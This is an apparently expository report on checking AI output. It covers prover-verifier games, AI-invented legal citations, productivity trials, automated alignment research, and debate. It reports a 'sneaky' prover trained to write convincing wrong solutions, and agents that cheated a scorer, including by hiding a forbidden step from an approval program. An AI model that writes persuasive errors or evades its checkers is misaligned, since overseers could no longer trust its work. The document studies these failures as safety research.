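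Users can accept fewer errors even when they detect a smaller share of them, if the model makes sufficiently fewer errors. If the detection rates also applied to the test questions, people would miss errors in about 11.8% of all answers before training (39.3% × 30%), 9.1% after ordinary training and 4.8% after the alternative. This calculation is only illustrative, since the descriptions came from a different task. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models' accuracy barely changed, so no such gain offset the fall in detection.

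The human test had only ten participants, and its prompt told the model to make bold guesses about unclear details, which produced more errors than a normal request would. About ten in eleven sentences were wrong, and the detection rate counts only the wrong ones, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Because the test was blinded, this is unlikely to explain the differences between the three versions, but the absolute rates are a poor guide to how well people would do when most sentences are right.

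### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model against a weaker checker, so that the model learns to write solutions the checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the final number right. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

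To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They left out four people whose verdicts were no better than chance and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. As training went on, people became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably. According to OpenAI's own summary, they made nearly twice as many errors. The model's reward depended only on the final number, not on whether its working was persuasive or easy to follow.

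The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. A sneaky prover earns one for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
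3. The new solutions, including the successful tricks, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The sneaky prover's role is to find the verifier's weaknesses. If the researchers rewarded only helpful solutions, the verifier might learn to accept a familiar style instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a stable outcome exists exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and no prover can make it accept a wrong one. Real language models do not meet the proof's assumptions, so evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

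In the experiments, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became more localised. One solution from late in training splits the cost of paint between two flatmates. They have 1,150 square feet to cover, and a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each flatmate owes $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The later steps follow from the wrong figure, so a reader who does not redo the division is likely to accept the answer.

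The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge from round to round, although no person took part in the training. By the end, people judged them about as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

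Their claim that people also found the sneaky solutions increasingly hard to judge has weaker support. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. The method also depended on the size of the verifier. The game worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computation used in initial training. A verifier a tenth of that size made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers add that better settings might have changed this.

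*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the loss of accuracy by using two models. One learns only to find correct solutions, and the other learns to translate them into a checkable form without changing the answer. Readers would then check the translation, which may not show how the first model reached its answer. This is acceptable if they want to know whether the answer is right, but not if they want to know how the model works.

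These experiments rely on problems with recorded answers, because the rewards in the game depend on whether each solution is right. School mathematics also suits a small verifier, which can follow each step. The experiments do not show whether a small verifier could train a larger model to write checkable arguments about history or medical treatment, where the verifier may lack the necessary facts.

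### Explanations, sources and critiques

The easiest way for users to get a model's help with checking its output is to ask for an explanation. Pang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and others, in which explanations from a language model helped people verify claims more efficiently but misled them when the explanations were wrong. An explanation can therefore raise a person's average accuracy and still make the most dangerous errors harder to catch. Whether it is worth having depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm would come from accepting a wrong output.

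Rewriting an explanation takes little effort, but it does not reliably help readers spot errors. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in more formal prose or in simpler language. All three lowered the balanced score on one set of school mathematics problems, and the effects elsewhere were small or inconsistent. Making the least confident answers sound less certain also helped little, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The readers in these experiments were language models. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study in which more readable formatting improved error detection by people, so layout may matter more to a person with limited time than to a language model.

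Two other methods raised the score more consistently, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with several other answers to the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08, from an average of about 0.76. The same method did not work reliably on factual questions. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewritten justification marked the claims that Sonnet had flagged. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09, from an average of about 0.65.

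These gains are modest, and Zhu and colleagues measured them only with models as readers. The second method also needs a fact-checker that has more information than the model that wrote the answer, and a user with access to one could ask it the original question instead. The method makes more sense when the outside information comes from another source, such as a database or a set of documents.

Links to sources can also provide outside information, but the reader still has to compare the source with the claim. Participants in Pang and colleagues' experiment had the evidence, a photograph, in front of them and still missed 23% to 40% of the errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage, but the trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with genuine quotations taken out of context, so confirming that a quotation appeared in the passage would not reveal the error. Oliveira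 and colleagues also found that plausible-looking citations could hide distortions of meaning. Sources are most useful when a line or two settles the claim, as in a table of election results, and less useful when the reader has to judge a long text as a whole.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw critiques from models trained to describe such flaws. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, and their critiques improved more with size than their summaries did. This is some of the most encouraging evidence that a model can help people check its own work.

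It also supports the claim, from the dispute about delegated work, that a flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. In the paint problem, a reader with 45 seconds may not recalculate every line, but can quickly confirm a note that 1,150 ÷ 400 is not 3.25. Critiques are less helpful if the reader cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one, because a persuasive but mistaken critique could lead them to reject a correct answer. Counting the flaws that people find does not measure this effect, so researchers also have to show people correct outputs with critiques attached and count how many they reject.

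## Court records, field studies and surveys of checking in practice

The people in these experiments knew to look for errors. At work, people decide for themselves whether to check an AI system's output, often with a deadline approaching. Court filings give the best record of what they do. American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and anyone can look up whether a decision exists. Even so, lawyers and people representing themselves keep citing decisions that a language model invented.

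The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases of American case law, at first copied in the full text of the invented case and added links. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer using them to check the citation could have found the case.

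People don't always check for more errors after one is found. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

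### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since spring 2025. He generally includes a decision only if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or implies, that a party relied on made-up material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. He finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and automatic extraction.

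Many entries list the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified", so an entry does not prove that AI caused the error. In one Missouri insurance case, the lawyers blamed typing mistakes and poor eyesight. The court did not believe them, but it later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source.

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Keckley (2026) also reports falls in the second and third quarters.

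Other reports describe a steep rise in the United States. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. This rise is compatible with the decline between quarters of 2026. Cases multiplied during 2025, peaked around the start of 2026 and then declined, but in early 2026 they were still far above the 2025 average.

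The size of the decline is uncertain because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counted 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older cases, and the figure for the third quarter of 2026 may grow too.

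Charlotin largely credits the decline to better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a *Nature* report, offers some support from another field. In a retest of 20 models, the newest ones almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. Earlier evidence from law was less encouraging. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Because GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, later models could still have caused the decline in 2026. The decline may also reflect judges becoming less inclined to write about a familiar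 problem.

### Three kinds of false citation

Legal Reader also reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Nearly all were of three kinds, listed here from the easiest to catch to the hardest:

| Error | How to catch it | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | 53% |
| The case exists, but the quotation is not in it | Search the text of the decision | 20% |
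| The case exists, but does not support the point | Read the decision and understand it | 26% |

Catching an invented case takes about a minute. The non-profit Free Law Project has a free tool that opens the case behind a citation, and software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million records. Hicks, writing for the project, points out that neither tool shows whether the case supports the argument. Somebody has to read the case to find out. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that do not support the principles claimed.

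Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database, or 42%, involved this third kind of error, in which a filing cites a real authority for something that authority does not support. The share is higher than LawDistrict's 26% partly because one filing can contain several kinds of error.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the checking. They planted errors in passages from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, and added statements by language models about what real cases had decided. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, Free Law Project's database. An agent using GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed cases, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Anyone who has the printed page can easily check a page number, but the numbering for many cases is available only in Westlaw and Lexis. How hard an error is to catch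 therefore depends on the checker's access to sources as well as on the kind of error.

The GPT-5 agent also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a known error, even though about a quarter of the citations in the collection were wrong. In an ordinary brief with fewer errors, a larger share of its alarms would probably be false. When Claude Code ran the model Opus 4.8, 76% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 63% of the errors. Some false alarms occurred because the free database is incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the genuine citations missing from the database, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

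Demir examined the hardest kind of error more directly. He gave models a passage that cites a case, along with several possible statements of what the court in that case had decided, and let them answer "none of these". In 1,670 items, he had removed the right statement. Six ordinary language models chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of these items. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also answered "none of these" in 26% of the items that did contain the right statement, compared with less than 8% for the language models. A lawyer using Jev would have fewer wrong citations to worry about but more unnecessary searches to do. Demir notes that a wrong citation is worse because it can end up in a filing, while an unnecessary search only takes time, but he knows of no measurement of how much worse it is. It is therefore unclear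 whether Jev's caution is worth the extra searches.

### Research tools for lawyers

Legal publishers sell AI tools that look up documents in their own databases before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Lexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three such tools on just over 200 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as supporting a statement.

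| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% |

Retrieving documents from a database mainly helps AI tools avoid citing cases that don't exist, which is the easiest kind of error to catch. It does much less to prevent them from misdescribing real cases. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a California rule on searching cars as valid law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A lawyer who followed the link would have found a real case on the right subject and would have discovered the mistake only by reading it. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overturned case without citing it, which left the reader with nothing to look up. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis, which gave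 them more chances to contain an error.

Grading these answers took legal judgment. When a fourth grader marked 48 of them without seeing the first verdicts, the two agreed on 85%.

The figures come from tests that Magesh and colleagues ran between March and May 2024, and the publishers have since released new products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covered neither Westlaw's CoCounsel nor Lexis's Protégé. Both companies disputed the results at the time, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that its internal tests showed a lower rate. The percentages should not be applied to today's tools, but the same kind of error still occurs. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, although every case cited in the brief was real.

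### Why court records give no error rate

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if somebody spots it, the court writes about it, and the decision becomes public. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) points out that citations drop out at each of these steps. Most American state trial courts, for instance, announce a result without a detailed written order. The number of recorded cases is therefore a product of four quantities:

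recorded cases = F × w × s × r,

where F is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, w is the share of them with a false citation, s is the share of those that somebody spots, and r is the share of spotted cases that lead to a decision Charlotin can find. Only the product is known. If F is 10,000, w is 5%, s is 50% and r is 40%, the database gains 100 cases. It also gains 100 if F is 20,000, w is 10%, s is 25% and r is 20%. There are then 2,000 filings with false citations instead of 500, and the database looks the same.

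A fall in recorded cases over time could mean that lawyers check more, that models make fewer mistakes, or that the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Invented cases are the easiest of the three kinds of error to notice, so they probably make up a larger share of recorded errors than of all errors in filings.

Counts of known cases differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning to 889 and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library. When Charlotin had 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025), but when he had 2,334, he told Robert that there were not that many, all things considered. The two remarks are compatible because courts receive a huge number of filings.

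### Invented references in medical papers

Researchers can calculate an error rate if they check every item instead of waiting for complaints. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University did this for 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the team classed a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 met this definition, about one in 24,000. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026.

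The publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, so a count of only the papers they had acted on would have included about 45. Some of the papers were recent, so publishers may have needed more time, but the difference shows how much a record of acknowledged errors can miss.

This audit detects only invented references, the equivalent of invented court cases, and does not check whether a real paper supports the claim it accompanies. The team suspects that language models caused much of the increase but does not rule out other causes, such as companies that sell fake papers. Topaz suggests that many people still use older models, which would explain why invented references have kept appearing even though the newest models rarely produce them.

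### How much time checking takes

In court, the person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who checks its output. If a lawyer files an AI-written brief without reading it, the opposing lawyers, the clerks and the judge have to check it. In a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, the opponent had no lawyer to spot three invented cases, so the court investigated them itself. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and choose more obscure cases, which are harder to verify. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

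When the same person produces and checks the work, researchers can measure AI's overall effect on time. METR did this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

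Checking was only part of the reason. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for the AI. All of them knew their projects very well, so they were fast without AI and it had less chance to help.

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and those may be the tasks on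 which AI saves the most time. The 19% slowdown in the first trial remains a sound result for early-2025 tools, but it doesn't reliably indicate how current tools affect developers' speed.

### Whether people say they check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, of whom 187 used language models. Of these users, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they sometimes do, depending on the case, and 11% said they never do. Many decided by what was at stake, checking material for a university essay, for example, but not the answer to an everyday question. Others checked only when an answer seemed strange, which will not catch errors that sound plausible.

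The sample was not representative of users in general. Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email between December 2024 and January 2025. About two thirds lived in Germany, most of the rest lived in Switzerland, and a quarter were students. The survey also showed people an example of a hallucination, which immediately made some of them more suspicious.

Two larger surveys that Ryser and colleagues cite seem to show less checking than their own. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked. The results may be closer than they look, because 62% of respondents in Ryser and colleagues' survey did not always check. That is close to the 66% if the KPMG figure includes people who skip the check only sometimes.

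All of these figures are self-reported. Some participants told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified the output, but also that they accepted its summaries uncritically. "Verifying" can mean anything from reading a source in full to glancing at a search result. Even people who always check may still miss errors, since participants in the laboratory experiments missed many. To learn how often people check, researchers would need records of what they do, such as which links they open before using an answer.

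### Checking as the scarce resource

Some economists expect checking to become the main limit on what people can do with AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the cost of producing work with AI is falling fast, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and expertise, which grow slowly. As production gets cheaper, checking makes up more of the total cost. Liu and colleagues describe a related effect in law. If AI makes briefs cheaper to write, people will probably file more, so courts may have more to check even if each brief contains fewer errors.

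AI can still save time when its work takes longer to check. Suppose a brief takes ten hours to write and two to check, so a lawyer finishes 3.3 in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the writing to one hour but doubles the checking to four, each brief takes five hours and the lawyer finishes eight. Output more than doubles, even though checking now takes up 80% of the lawyer's time instead of 17%. A lawyer who skipped the checks could file 40 briefs a week, but the court would then have to do the checking.

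Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the delay moves to later stages such as testing. A longer backlog is not necessarily a loss, since it may contain better ideas to choose from. The estimate of time saved may be unreliable, because developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, and because Google sells AI.

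Some institutions have responded by setting new requirements for people who submit work. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under their names, and each paper must come with a video of an author explaining it. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

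The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Making a video takes an author time, and it gives reviewers, before they start checking a proof, some evidence that at least one person understands the argument, though it does not show that the proof is correct.

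## Judging the work of more general systems

A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without reading it could have checked it, because lawyers know how to look up a case. A more general system may produce work that nobody available has the skill to check. Researchers cannot yet study systems that outperform experts at almost everything, because none exist. They simulate the problem instead, usually by having a layperson or a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to questions that the researchers can score. These experiments measure today's models, so any conclusion about systems that surpass all their checkers is an extrapolation.

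### When nobody has fixed the task

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) approaches the problem from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as aircraft software. Engineers of these systems want assurance, meaning good reasons to believe that a system will fail no more often than some stated limit, such as once in a million uses. If a system has a specific function, they can look at what it does and where people will use it, work out what harm it could cause, and write requirements to prevent that harm. The developers of a general-purpose model would have to do this for every job that anyone might give it. A company that builds one product around the model can still write requirements for that product.

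Without a specification, developers rely on testing, which works badly when past cases are a poor guide to new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety engineer Koopman, in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen all of its faults and had the chance to fix them. The second system's developers will have seen about 1,000 failures, nearly all with different causes, and 99% of the faults will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose models to resemble the second system, so minor failures would become rarer as the models improve but serious ones would not. They made this forecast in mid-2025 and give no measurements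 to support it.

Some tools can check an AI's output without depending on how the AI produced it, as Lean does with proofs. Engineers can similarly simulate a proposed aircraft. But a design may be too original for the tool, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention that an aerodynamic simulator might be unable to handle an aircraft with different left and right sides. For a military or business strategy, there may be no reliable tool. People are an imperfect substitute, because they tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely, and a layperson probably can't verify an explanation of medical advice.

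An organisation can also let a system make mistakes and learn from them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a good strategy when failures are tolerable, but it fails when the harm is irreversible.

Deciding whether a powerful new AI system is safe to release combines all of these difficulties. Nobody can fully specify "safe", earlier systems were less capable, the reviewers may understand less than the system does, and they may discover a mistake too late. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do the research behind such decisions. It argues that the agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for safety even if none of them were trying to deceive.

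One reason is that the agents' errors would be correlated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post on the same argument, explains that this is because the agents share training data and methods. Suppose five studies support a conclusion and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about one time in 3,000. If all five rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, they will all be wrong at least one time in ten. Reviewers who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident. The post cites undetected errors in current models' work on hard tasks, but the claim about misleading safety cases concerns a practice that has barely begun.

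### Research that a program can score

Some safety research has a measurable result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and invented claims. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and received a score.

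Each method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well in 40% of test cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method scored (85 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 75%. Each kind of behaviour had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method could not succeed by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting another. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

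The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The agents tried 44 to 221 methods for each behaviour, so the best scores are partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviours. The improvements also carried over to simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger, though even these models were small by current standards.

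Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best methods did better, closing 85% of the gap for deception compared with the researchers' 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could revise theirs for up to 48 hours. The comparison shows the value of fast feedback at least as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

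Agents can also cheat a program that scores their results. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the program that had to approve their code. The approval program used the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their weaknesses.

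A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the researchers' question. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research group Arcadia Impact in which agents often misunderstood the purpose of a task while working to raise its score. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions. Although a program could score the results quickly, people still had to work out what the scores meant.

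### Research that only experts can judge

No program can score a research proposal before anyone has carried it out. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell which proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience were recruited to judge them. Each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of the researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

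The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The answer counted as correct for each pair is the preference of one researcher who reported strong confidence about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and estimated that another expert would agree with them 77% of the time.

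The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Someone tossing a coin for 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best result is only just distinguishable from guessing, and chance could explain all the others.

These results could mean that the models have poor research judgment, or that the labels are a poor measure of it. Expert labels establish what certain experts preferred. They do not establish which project would have taught people more, since nobody carried the projects out. The agreement among experts gives a rough idea of how accurate the labels could be. Suppose that each pair has a truly better proposal and that each expert identifies it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

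a² + (1 − a)².

If two experts are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and agree on 77% of pairs, each is right about 87% of the time. A judge who was right about every pair would therefore agree with the labels only about 87% of the time, and a model that scored much higher would be reproducing the experts' mistakes, as large image classifiers do with ImageNet's wrong labels. If the experts share a bias, the labels may be much less accurate than 87%, and even perfect agreement couldn't rule this out, because people who make the same mistake also agree.

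Baig and colleagues also had to discard most of their data to reach 77%. Before the discussions, and with no filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. The benchmark consists of relatively clear cases. On typical pairs, there may be little expert consensus for a model to match.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no experiment can resolve that. Lack of time may also have contributed. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither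 they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by using past results. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* describes a collection of 11,488 pairs of ideas, each labelled by which idea later did better on a benchmark. These labels cover only ideas that somebody tried and reported, however, and a high benchmark score does not show that a project was worth doing.

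### Experiments as checkers

In the natural sciences, an experiment can check an idea that no expert could confirm by reading. Suppose a model designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, and only one design in ten does. A biologist can test each design in the laboratory and discard the failures, just as a user can discard wrong solutions to a differential equation.

But the test covers only binding. A medicine also has to reach the right part of the body without doing serious harm, and finding out whether it does takes years of trials.

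An experiment also needs a prediction to test. Suppose AI agents search DNA databases and report a new group of enzymes whose function nobody knows. Other biologists can look up the DNA sequences to confirm that they exist, but they have no prediction to test until somebody proposes a function. It would also be hard to check that the discovery is new, because a literature search would miss any team that had made the same finding but not yet published it.

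### How debate works

Many questions have no quick experiment. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems could help a less able judge by arguing against each other:

1. Both systems receive a question and give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements in support of their own answer or against the other's.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
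4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

For example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate in front of a judge about where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport problem or know about the express service, because each debater had a reason to mention whatever hurt the other's case.

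A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous, because the debaters follow only the part they disagree about. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and she answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it. Alice splits that range into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. After two more splits, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge, who has only had to add small numbers, checks that 15 = 3 × 5 and rules for Bob. The same method needs only about 40 splits for a range of a trillion numbers.

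Irving and colleagues connect this to complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can do only easy computations, in the sense used for the class P. If the judge answers alone, only questions in P are within reach. If one system can offer evidence x for the judge to check, the judge can also settle questions in NP. If a second system can reply with y, the first has a winning statement exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (x, y).

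Each further turn of the debate adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe this class is much larger than NP.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the link between the theorem and real debates an analogy. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question. In their one experiment, a simple program had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels, and 59.4% of the time without a debate. The agents could not alter the pixels they revealed, whereas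 debaters who use words can make false statements.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The most serious objection to debate came from people trying to make it work. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

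Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians knew was not prime, although nobody knew its factors at the time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without information about the factors. The honest debater can use a test for primes to prove that the number has factors, but the dishonest one can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different, but in the physics debates they could not find a reliable difference between honest and obfuscated arguments.

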